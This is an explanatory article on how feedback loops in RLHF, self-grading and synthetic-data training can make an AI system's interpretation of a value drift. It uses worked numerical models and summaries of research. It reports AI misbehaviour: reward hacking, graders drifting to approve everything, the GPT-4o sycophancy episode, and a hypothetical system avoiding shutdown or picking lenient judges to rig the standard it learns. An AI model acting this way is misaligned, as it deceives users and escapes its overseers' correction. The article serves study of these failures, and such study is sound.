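# Feedback loops and gradual drift in AI systems that learn human values

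## How a system learns a value from feedback, and what drift means

Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings, corrections or instructions, and acting on the result. Developers of AI systems rely on it for qualities such as helpfulness or respect, which people recognise more easily than they can define. The system's interpretation is its current estimate of what a value requires, including which cases the value covers. This interpretation should match a target, which is what people actually mean and want. The target may be vague, and it may change.

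A system that learns a value from feedback also acts, and its actions affect what people see and respond to. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output affects its own later input. The loop may correct, preserve or enlarge an early error in how the system interprets the value, possibly through steps that each look too small to matter. Value drift is gradual change in the values that a person, group or system acts on, whether or not the change is for the worse.

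Well before chatbots were in wide use, researchers worried about whether a system's interpretation would match its target. In the abstract of a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which appears in the institute's *New report* (2015), Nate Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the program might fit human intentions poorly. He discussed ways a system could instead learn what to value, including from labelled examples. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a system first learn what to achieve from a user's feedback, while separate training teaches it how. Much of current practice still follows that division.

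### The training cycle

People can give feedback by demonstrating a task, rating an attempt at it, comparing two attempts or correcting one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers that use these kinds of feedback. For language models, developers mostly use comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Metz and colleagues consider this a very limited way for people to convey what they know and want.

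The usual method for turning such judgements into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated since) describes three steps. Engineers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect people's comparisons of its answers and use them to fit a reward model, a program that predicts people's judgements by giving each answer a single score. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score well.

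The standard reward model rests on a simple formula. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

A one-point lead predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead about 88%. Engineers adjust the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions. Comparisons alone therefore rank cases from more to less respectful, but they don't set a cut-off below which a case no longer counts as respectful. That cut-off has to come from another source, such as yes-or-no verdicts on individual cases.

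In the last step, the reward model replaces the human judges. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the system moves away from its starting point, because the scores are least reliable for answers unlike those that people judged. People judge relatively few answers; the reward model for InstructGPT, an influential OpenAI system from 2022, learned from comparisons on about 33,000 requests. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem: people care about far more than they can show in their actions, so a system must predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx is optimistic about solving it because he thinks human values have a rational structure that lets a system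 infer some of them from others.

Developers usually repeat the three steps. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a reward model can fail to match human preferences at the high end of its scale, because it learned from the early system's mostly mediocre answers. Developers therefore have the improved system write new answers, ask people to judge them, refit the reward model and train the system again. Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many such rounds. Meta collected the preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, and under a typical contract a data supplier delivers a new batch every week for six weeks. Other language models now supply some of the judgements, though the leading laboratories still value human ones highly.

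Repetition closes the loop. The system that comes out of one round writes the answers that people judge in the next.

### What can move

Suppose an online forum uses an AI moderation assistant to hide disrespectful messages. Every message has a severity from 0, for perfect courtesy, to 100, for vicious abuse, and most members consider messages above about 60 disrespectful. After early training, the assistant hides only messages above 70, so it leaves up those between 60 and 70. Moderators review some of its decisions each month, and engineers use the reviews to fit a new reward model and retrain the assistant.

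Four things here can change independently. The assistant's interpretation changes if retraining shifts its line from 70 to 74. Its behaviour, meaning which messages it hides, usually follows its interpretation but need not. If the operators tell it to hide a message only after two complaints, its behaviour changes but its line does not. People's values change if members still call a message at 65 disrespectful but mind it less, perhaps because they now value frank argument more. The meaning of the word changes if members stop calling that message disrespectful, so that the line in ordinary use moves from 60 to 66. This is meaning change, a gradual change in which cases a value word covers, as distinct from how much people care about the value.

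Keeping these apart matters when judging any particular change. If ordinary usage shifted to 70, the assistant would become accurate without having learned anything, and another assistant that had correctly started at 60 would become wrong. A change in interpretation may also be an improvement, since some feedback loops correct themselves.

An outside observer can directly see only a system's behaviour, so that is what existing measurements track. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked language models 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics at successive points in their training. They had another model, GPT-4o, classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Their "drift magnitude" is the change in the probability of a given stance between two points in training, and their "drift time" is the fraction of training steps before that probability comes close to its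 highest or lowest level. When a small Llama 3 model was trained to imitate WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of the steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic collection, that probability hardly changed, but its probability of taking a supportive stance rose by 0.15.

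Later training on a standard set of comparisons did much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressing the same values, so the comparisons carried little information about values. When the researchers built a set in which the two answers clearly differed in their values, the same kind of training could reshape the model's stances. They call the effect of the standard set "minimal", which seems a little strong, since one training method raised support on climate change by 0.27. The study shows how to measure a shift in expressed values and that the choice of data largely determines it. It does not test a feedback loop, because the data was fixed and no model's answers influenced what it learned from next.

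Drift, meaning gradual movement over many rounds, is easy to confuse with three other problems. The first is a one-time error, such as a mislabelled batch that moves the assistant's line to 70, where it stays. The second is a failing proxy, where the system learns to exploit weak spots in a fixed reward model, so scores rise while people's satisfaction falls. The third is a change in the messages the assistant receives, such as new slang, while its learned line stays the same. Any of the three can start a drift if its effects enter the next round's data.

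### A simple model of the loop

How much an early error matters depends on how much of it survives each round. That share is the gain. An illustration, far simpler than any real training process, needs one line:

next error = gain × present error + new error per round.

Suppose the assistant starts with no error and each round of retraining adds 1 point of new error because of a small, constant fault in the reviews. If the gain is below 1, the total error levels off at new error ÷ (1 − gain), where the amount lost each round equals the amount added.

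| Gain | Error after 20 rounds | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | stays at 2 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | settles at 10 |
| 1 | 20 | reaches 100 after 100 rounds |
| 1.1 | 57 | grows faster and faster |

The size of a fault alone is a poor guide to the harm it will do. The fault is the same in every row, but with a gain of 0.5 it misplaces the line by only two points, which hardly anyone would notice. With a gain of 1.1 it ruins the assistant well before round 20, because an error of 40 already puts the line at 100, the top of the scale, where nothing counts as disrespectful.

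Suppose the assistant starts at 70, as in the example, with an error of 10. With a gain of 0.5, the error falls to 6, then 4, then 3, and approaches 2. With a gain of 0.9, each round carries over nine points of error and adds one, so the line stays at 70. With a gain of 1.1, the error rises to 12, then 14.2, and passes 40 in the tenth round.

The model is greatly simplified. In a real system, the gain can vary by topic and by round, and new errors may not all push in the same direction. If each error were equally likely to push the line up or down, then with a gain of 1 the total error after 100 rounds would typically be about 10 instead of 100. A small fault is dangerous when it always pushes in the same direction and the loop does not shrink the error.

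Two questions follow, and the rest of the subject turns on them: what sets the gain, and how would anyone notice a slow change?

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the closest experiment on the gain. The researchers put a small language model through four rounds of the training cycle, with a much larger reward model in place of human judges. When they restarted each round from the original model and fitted the new reward model to all the comparisons gathered so far, the gap between the learned scores and the judge's scores narrowed from round to round, with little further improvement after the third. They also tried continuing each round from the latest version of the system. Once that version had learned to exploit the reward model's weak spots, it did not recover, and its average score from the judge never rose above zero in the third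 and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result improved results on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

Wolf and colleagues did not estimate a gain, but their first arrangement behaves like a loop with a gain below 1, in which errors fade towards a small remainder. Their second behaves like a loop that carries its errors forward almost in full. The difference came from the engineering, specifically what each round inherited from the one before. An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), suggests why a remainder persists. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of training into k rounds with fresh feedback raises the final true score in proportion to the logarithm of k, so each doubling of the number of rounds brings the same benefit. But more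 rounds do not reduce one part of the loss, which includes the loss that arises because an answer with a very high score owes some of that score to the reward model's random errors.

Lambert describes a similar dependence on inheritance in models that train repeatedly on their own text. Small mistakes can grow over successive rounds if the text is unfiltered and comes from a single model, but strict filtering and mixing in human writing largely prevent this. All of this evidence is limited because the standard of correctness stays fixed. The judge in Wolf and colleagues' experiment was a program whose preferences and use of words could not change in response to the answers, whereas moderators on a real forum may get used to what they see.

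Drift is hard to notice, even in the invented example. With a gain of 1, the assistant's line moves one point a month, so a reviewer who compares each version with the previous one finds a difference of only one point each time. To see that the line had moved 20 points in 20 months, the reviewer would need to compare it with an anchor, a fixed reference such as an old set of judged messages. Because "disrespectful" is a vague word, the reviewer may not even be able to say that a one-point change made the assistant treat any message wrongly. The stationary error at a gain of 0.9 is even harder to notice, because the assistant's line never moves and comparing it with old judgements reveals the error only if those judgements were right to begin with.

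Experienced teams can miss larger changes than these. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) traces the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It began to withdraw the update within days. This was an abrupt change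 rather than slow drift, which probably made it easier to notice. If the same shift had been spread over twenty updates, users and testers would have had much less to react to at any one time.

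## How a system's present interpretation decides what evidence it gets

A feedback loop can shrink an error only if evidence against the error reaches the system and the system gives it weight. The system's present interpretation affects both, because it can determine which cases people review and how the system reads their responses. In much current training, a model also produces the examples or grades it learns from. So an error can persist even if nobody's values change and the system does nothing to influence people.

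### Selecting the cases

Suppose the forum's moderators review only the messages that the assistant hides, because checking everything would take too long. Members consider messages that score above 60 disrespectful. If the assistant starts with its line at 50, it hides messages between 50 and 60, the moderators restore them, and retraining moves the line up to 60. If it starts at 70, it leaves up everything between 60 and 70, and no moderator sees those messages. The messages moderators do see are all disrespectful, so they always uphold the assistant's decisions. This is a self-confirming error, which means that the error causes the system to receive only evidence that supports it.

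Both assistants start ten points off, but the gain is close to 0 for one and 1 for the other. Operators won't see this difference in the usual performance figures. If they track the share of the assistant's decisions that moderators uphold, an assistant at 70 scores 100%, and so would one at 95.

One-sided review can also turn random errors into drift in one direction. The reviews undo any movement of the line below 60 but leave movement above it alone, so one-point errors that were equally likely to push the line up or down would no longer cancel out. After 100 rounds, they would put the line seven or eight points too high on average.

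*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses a higher-stakes setting mathematically. Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will occur and sends patrols there. The crimes that officers discover are then added to the records used for the next prediction. The paper models this with two districts, A and B, one patrol a day, and an urn of balls in two colours, one for each district. Each day the software draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour. Each district has a constant true crime rate, and officers discover crime at that rate when they patrol there. The software keeps only the number of balls of each colour.

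On an average day, then,

balls added for A = A's share of the urn × crime rate in A,

and likewise for B. Suppose the daily chance of discovering a crime is 11% in A and 10% in B, and the urn starts half and half. A gains 11 balls for every 10 that B gains. This tilts the urn towards A, so A receives more patrols and gains still more. Patrols in proportion to crime would spend about 52% of their days in A. Ensign and colleagues prove that A's share instead approaches 100%, however small the difference in crime rates. If the rates are exactly equal, the share settles wherever the initial records and early luck happen to take it, and nothing pulls it back to half.

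The proof describes the long run, which takes a very long time to arrive when the districts have nearly equal crime rates. By the same averages, A's share reaches only 56% by the time B's count has grown tenfold, and 90% only after it has grown more than three billion-fold. If crime were three times as common in A, A's share would reach 90% by the time B's count had tripled. Over any realistic period, biased records at the start would probably do more harm than a small difference in crime rates. A district that starts with three quarters of the recorded crime keeps three quarters of the patrols on average, even if its true crime rate is the same as its neighbour's.

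The urn goes wrong because it counts discoveries and ignores how many patrols it took to make them. The repair is to give a discovery less weight when it comes from a district that the software was likely to choose. After each discovery, the software draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball has the other colour. On average,

balls added for A = A's share × crime rate in A × B's share,

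balls added for B = B's share × crime rate in B × A's share.

Both lines now contain both shares, so only the crime rates differ. The districts gain balls in the ratio 11 to 10, and the urn settles at the correct 52%.

Crimes that residents report enter the records without a patrol. Ensign and colleagues find that such reports weaken the runaway loop but can't remove it without a correction of this kind. On the forum, complaints from members would similarly provide some evidence about messages between 60 and 70, though mostly from the members most willing to complain.

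Reweighting can't correct the forum's reviews, because moderators never review visible messages and there are no verdicts on them to weight. Reweighting is also unreliable when the chance of review is very small. If moderators see one in a hundred messages of some kind, each message they see has to count a hundred times, so a single mistaken verdict can move the line a long way.

The forum therefore needs random audits, in which moderators also review a sample of the messages that the assistant left up. Audits are a slow way to find rare errors. If 200 of 10,000 visible messages score between 60 and 70, an audit of 100 finds two of them on average and none about 13% of the time. Moderators could concentrate on messages close to the assistant's line, but the assistant's own scores determine which messages those are, so this review would miss a new insult that the assistant scores at 20.

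In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argues that any system that shapes its own stream of data must keep covering every kind of case that an outside judge would care about. Even feedback that never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one, he argues, does not guarantee that the system will ever try the better one.

### Interpreting ambiguous feedback

Audits show people the neglected messages, but the assistant still has to interpret people's responses. Members object to moderation decisions for many reasons and often say nothing when they disagree.

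Suppose the assistant considers two possibilities, that the line is at 70 or at 60, and assigns odds of 9 to 1 in favour of 70. It leaves up a message at 65 and records whether a particular member objects. By Bayes' rule,

new odds for 70 = old odds × (chance of this response if the line is at 70 ÷ chance if it is at 60).

If the assistant assumes that members object 60% of the time when it is wrong and 40% of the time when it is right, each objection multiplies the odds in favour of 70 by two thirds. Five objections bring the odds down to about 1.2 to 1, so the assistant still favours 70, and a sixth brings them below even. If it assumes 90% and 10% instead, each objection divides the odds by nine, so a single objection brings them level. The members say the same thing in both cases, but the assistant makes different assumptions about how informative an objection is.

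Silence counts as evidence too. At assumed objection rates of 60% and 40%, each silence cancels one objection, so the assistant needs six more objections than silences. If members do object 60% of the time, this takes about 30 messages on average. But if the line is at 60 and members object to only 45% of these messages, because many don't bother, a hundred messages bring 45 objections and 55 silences. The odds in favour of the wrong line then rise from 9 to 1 to about 520 to 1. Every response was honest and the assistant calculated correctly, but it had assumed that people speak up more often than they do.

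An assistant could try to learn how reliable each member is, but its present interpretation also affects that estimate. Suppose half the members are careful, objecting 90% of the time when the assistant is wrong and 10% when it is right, while the other half object to half of all messages regardless of content. A member the assistant knows nothing about objects to the message at 65. The assistant's confidence in 70 falls from 90% to 79%, and its estimate that this member is careful falls from 50% to 26%. If it had started 90% confident in 60, the same objection would have raised its estimate that the member is careful to 62%. It takes four objections from this member before the assistant considers 60 more likely than 70, compared with two from a member known to be careful. This reasoning is sound, because people who contradict a well-supported belief are often mistaken, but it protects the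 belief just as well when the belief is wrong.

More evidence can't lead a system to the truth if the truth isn't among the possibilities it considers. Suppose the assistant considers only 70 and 80, while the true line is 60. Objections to leaving up messages at 75 favour 70. Objections to messages at 65 don't favour either possibility, because both imply that those messages are acceptable and that any objections are noise. As responses come in, the assistant becomes almost certain of 70. Bayes' rule shifts confidence towards whichever listed possibility best predicts the data, but it can't add a new one.

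Standard reward models give each answer a single score, so they can't represent groups of people with different rankings. If 60% of people choose answer A over answer B, the standard formula gives A a lead of 0.4 points. The lead is the same whether everyone is nearly indifferent or 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. Collecting more comparisons makes this estimate more precise but never reveals whether people are divided.

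Researchers have long argued about how dangerous a missing possibility would be in a very capable system. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays an exchange between Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell's group proposes "assistance games", in which a system aims to satisfy a person's preferences but must infer them from the person's behavior. If the person reaches for the off switch, the system should treat this as evidence that its plan is bad. Because it is unsure what the person wants, letting itself be switched off may serve the person better than acting on any of its guesses.

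Yudkowsky objects that, by its own standards, the system would do better to avoid being switched off, gather the remaining information about the person, and then pursue its final estimate. If its method of inferring preferences is faulty, that estimate will be wrong, and by then it will learn nothing new from further protests. Russell replies that giving a system a method for finding human preferences is real progress, much as writing a correct square-root algorithm is progress compared with guessing the root. He also maintains that a system that starts from weak assumptions and gradually narrows them would allow itself to be switched off. Yudkowsky grants that a rule for learning preferences is probably far simpler than the preferences themselves, but denies that this makes a system with a faulty rule any easier to stop.

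Yudkowsky seems to be right on the narrow question of missing possibilities. If the forum's assistant is unsure whether the line is 70 or 80, it has a reason to listen to members only until it settles on one of those numbers, and its uncertainty doesn't protect against the true line being 60. Russell's case is strongest where designers can keep the range of possibilities wide enough to include the truth, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for human values.

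Two checks can help with ordinary systems. Operators can measure how people respond, instead of assuming it, by mixing in messages whose status nobody disputes and counting the objections. This measurement may not apply to difficult cases, because people probably respond differently to a message at 65 than to one at 90. Operators can also compare the system's predictions with what happens. If every possibility on the list predicts objections to 10% of messages at 65 but members object to half of them, something is missing. The mismatch doesn't show what is missing, though, and a system that allows for very unreliable people can treat almost any mismatch as noise.

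### Writing and grading its own training data

When models supply some of the judgements in training, their interpretations enter the data. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's method for training a harmless assistant, which uses about ten written principles in place of all human labels for harm.

The method begins with a model trained only to be helpful. The model answers requests designed to draw out harmful content, criticises each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it, often several times. Engineers train a model to imitate the final versions. This model then writes pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a language model chooses the better answer in each pair according to a principle. Engineers use these choices and human judgements about helpfulness to train the reward model for the final reinforcement learning stage.

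The wording of the principles stays fixed, but a model decides how they apply to each case. Bai and colleagues describe this stage as distilling language models' interpretations of the principles. An instruction to avoid disrespect doesn't specify how much disrespect is too much. If the model applying it draws the line at 70 on a scale of disrespect, it will mark an answer at 65 as acceptable, and the new assistant will learn the same line. One pass like this copies any error in that line but doesn't necessarily enlarge it.

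In the original experiments, the copied interpretation was fairly good by outside standards. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained with human labels for harm. On 438 test comparisons, large models that reasoned before choosing performed nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But Bai and colleagues warn that automating supervision may make decisions harder for people to see.

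Drift can compound when a model grades its own answers and learns from those grades. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with a version of Meta's Llama 2 and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade. The model then wrote four answers to each new request and graded them out of five. The next version learned to prefer the highest-graded answer to the lowest-graded one, then wrote and graded the answers for the following round.

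On human rankings held out of training, the model's grades matched people's choice between two answers 78.7% of the time after training on the human examples, 80.4% after one round on self-graded answers and 81.7% after two. Its answers also improved, according to GPT-4 and the researchers' own blind comparisons. But the average answer more than doubled in length, and both people and models tend to rate longer answers more highly. Among the answers the model gave full marks, the share that people also ranked highest rose at first and then fell slightly, from 44.3% to 43.2%. Yuan and colleagues call the results preliminary and didn't test what happens over many rounds.

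Researchers have since run much longer experiments, mostly on mathematics, with an even simpler form of self-grading, in which the model answers a problem many times and treats its most common answer as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable checkers, reports that this can help considerably on small sets of problems. One model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 12.9 to 40.2. On large training sets, every self-generated reward in one comparison eventually collapsed, by roughly 1,000 training steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, the rewards' accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward the model gave itself kept rising.

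Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, explain why confident mistakes do the most damage. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving one wrong answer seven times, the right answer twice and another wrong answer once. Majority voting rewards the most common answer, so it rewards the seven mistakes and withholds the reward from the two correct answers, which means nine of the ten answers are scored wrongly. If the model had been less sure, giving the most common wrong answer four times and the right one three times, seven would be scored wrongly. When the most common answer is correct, all ten are scored correctly. Training on these rewards therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, right or wrong.

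Tan and colleagues tested this on synthetic arithmetic problems by varying each kind of reward error separately. Tying rewards more closely to the model's own judgment helped when that judgment was right and hurt when it was wrong. Rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones.

Errors can also spread from one question to another. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) attributes the collapse to all problems sharing the same model, so that an accidental push towards one answer affects the other problems and grows. In a small model, removing the shared component prevented the collapse entirely. If value judgements behave similarly, which nobody has shown, a mistaken interpretation on one topic could spread to topics where the original feedback was sound.

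*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes another failure, in models that judge whether their own answers meet a requirement. Such a model can earn more reward by writing better answers or by grading more leniently, and ordinary training doesn't favour the first. Without safeguards, the grader drifted towards approving almost everything, and the model's score on a standard test of following instructions fell by about 19 points over 400 steps. In the forum example, the assistant's line would move towards 100 while its reported success rate improved.

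Models also tend to favour their own answers when they act as judges, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines for open-ended tasks. A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) separates justified preferences from unjustified ones by having several models from other families judge the same answers. The bias persists even when the judge isn't told which model wrote each answer. Adjusting the judge's internal activity reversed up to 97% of the unjustified preferences, but these were identified using other models' judgments, and those models may share mistakes.

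A model can collapse in training even when it doesn't grade its own work. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a model that learned competitive programming using grades from an automatic code checker. Its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes from results like this that the training procedure alone can cause a collapse.

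Self-grading also has theoretical support. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers guarantees for an iterative process in which the reward for an answer depends on the probability the model already assigns to it. This process makes the model favour its most likely answers more consistently, which helps when those answers are good but offers no obvious way to correct a settled interpretation that is wrong.

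Schaul points out that feedback can correct a system's behaviour, but a closed system has no way to correct the feedback itself. The natural remedy is an outside grader. Tan and colleagues replaced the single model's vote with the combined votes of several different models, which improved on the best self-grading method by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training on verified answers. Even unreliable outside information can help. *Checking the Checkers* cites an external tool whose positive verdicts were correct only 25% to 39% of the time. Using those verdicts to adjust the weight of each vote beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons, but using them to discard answers made the results worse.

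Outside grades have to reach the right cases. In another study that *Checking the Checkers* covers, getting correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Targeted labels work well once someone has an idea where the errors are, but random audits can still turn up errors that nobody suspects. According to the review, methods for stabilising training without any outside signal only postpone the collapse and can't correct a shared answer that is consistently wrong.

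Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with known answers, which is the only reason the researchers could see accuracy falling. A forum has no answer key for respect, so its operators would see the system's self-assigned score rise and would need fresh judgements from members to learn whether the rise reflected real improvement. Graders from outside the loop can also agree on a mistake, particularly if they are models that learned from similar data.

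### The goblin metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example in a commercial system. The company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time. The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

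During training, OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage Nerdy's playful style. An audit compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the signal tended to score the outputs with those words higher. In effect, the learned interpretation of playfulness had come to include talking about goblins.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded examples contain a verbal tic. The tic then appears more often in the answers the model writes during training. Engineers use such answers as examples for the model to imitate, which makes it even more likely to produce the tic. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

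OpenAI did not measure how much the reuse of outputs contributed, and its report suggests another cause that may have been enough. The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, yet during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion when it wasn't. The model had apparently carried what it learned in one setting over to others before anyone reused its answers. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality and still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Reuse could explain this, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly. OpenAI then removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, so a later decline alone couldn't show which change mattered more. Training two otherwise identical models, only one of them on filtered examples, could separate the two causes.

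No evaluation score fell sharply, and a single "little goblin" in an answer seemed harmless. OpenAI found the pattern because users and employees noticed an odd word, which is easy to search for. If an assistant's threshold for disrespect moves from 60 to 61, there is no such word to notice or search for.

### Replacing human data or adding to it

The effect of training on a model's output depends heavily on what happens to the human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in a generative model's performance as successive generations train on more and more AI-generated material. Rare cases tend to disappear first. Suppose 1% of disrespectful messages use a subtle form of mockery, and each generation learns only from 100 examples written by the one before. The first set has a 37% chance of containing none of this mockery. If the next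 model never produces any, all later generations will lack it too.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) compares the main ways studied of handling training data across generations of models. In the best-known experiments, by Shumailov and colleagues, each generation's output replaces the previous data, and the models gradually lose information about the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prevented this collapse by keeping the original data and adding each new batch to it. *Position* (2025), a paper on misunderstandings about model collapse, calls the replacement scenario highly unrealistic because existing internet data remains available after a model is trained.

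Suppose the assistant in the forum example starts with the correct line and labels a new batch of messages for each round of retraining. A constant bias makes its labels one point more lenient than its current line. All batches are the same size, and retraining sets the new line at the average of the data.

| Data for each retraining | Error after 20 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
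| Newest batch only | 20 | past the top of the scale |
| Original human batch plus all later batches | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Newest batch, with people labelling 10% of it correctly | 7.9 | 9 |

Keeping the old data greatly slows the drift but never stops it, because the original human batch becomes a smaller share of the total every round. Adding fresh human labels reduces the gain to 0.9, so the error can't go above 9. Keeping the old data gives a smaller error than adding fresh labels for about the first 12,000 rounds, which is far longer than any real system would run. A forum could do both, and its error would be smaller than with either method alone.

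Research supports the contrast between replacing data and adding to it, with some reservations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk and finds that bias speeds up collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. The outcome also depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains and how the training set grows.

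Old human judgements can keep an interpretation from drifting only for the kinds of cases they cover. If the forum's first batch contained no sarcasm, keeping that batch forever would not correct a misreading of sarcasm, and all the later examples would come from the assistant that makes this mistake.

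## When a system can influence the feedback it learns from

A system that learns what people want while it is acting can gain by changing their answers. It will measure its success by whatever standard it ends up learning, so it does better if that standard is easy to meet. The system can't gain this way if it finishes learning before it starts to act, as happens within each round of standard training.

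Suppose the forum's assistant gets a point for every decision that meets whatever standard it has learned by the end of the year, and it can choose which moderators to consult. Strict moderators care about fine distinctions that the assistant often gets wrong, while lenient ones care only about obvious abuse, so the assistant will get more points if it consults only the lenient ones. An assistant that never sees messages between 60 and 70 also learns from skewed evidence, but as a side effect rather than because the skew raises its score.

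### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, put this problem into exact terms. An agent takes a series of actions and observes something after each one. The complete record of actions and observations is a history, h. A reward function, R, assigns every history a number for how well things went. A learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function once the history is complete, written P(R | h). The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, and it looks for the policy with the highest

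value of π = Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h).

Here Σ_h sums over all possible histories, Σ_R sums over all reward functions, and P(h | π) is the probability that the policy π leads to history h. The history affects both R(h), how much the agent achieves by a given standard, and P(R | h), how likely the agent is to use that standard. The agent can therefore raise the total by achieving more or by making a generous standard more probable.

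The running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. The child gets 10 points under the banker's reward function but only 1 under the doctor's, because it is easier to succeed as a banker. The kind of learning this represents depends on what the child believes about the parents.

Learning is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle which reward function is right and the agent's actions only help it discover those facts. In symbols, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) such that, for every history,

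P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

An environment, μ, is a full description of how the world would respond to any action. P(R | μ) is the probability that R is the right reward function in that environment, and P(μ | h) is the agent's confidence, after history h, that it is in that environment. The child's learning has this form if the parents are certain to agree but the child doesn't know what they agree on. The child then learns the same fact from either parent.

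Learning is unriggable if the agent can't push the expected result in any direction. Write E(h) for the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The requirement is that

Σ_h P(h | π) × E(h)

comes out the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the expected result is half banker and half doctor, so the learning is unriggable.

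It is still influenceable, meaning that the result depends on the child's action as well as on facts about the world. Suppose the environment is one where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banker, which is possible only if banker is the right answer in every environment consistent with her answer, including this one. By the same reasoning, if the child hears "doctor" from the father, doctor must be the right answer in this environment. They can't both be right, so the probabilities P(R | μ) that the definition requires don't exist.

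If the child knows in advance that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the learning is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Asking the mother earns 10 points and asking the father earns 1.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Whatever policy π the agent plans to follow, the average confidence it expects to have in an environment μ later equals its present confidence, P(μ), because otherwise it should revise that confidence now. Averaging the uninfluenceable formula over histories therefore gives an expected probability of R equal to Σ_μ P(μ) × P(R | μ), which does not depend on π.

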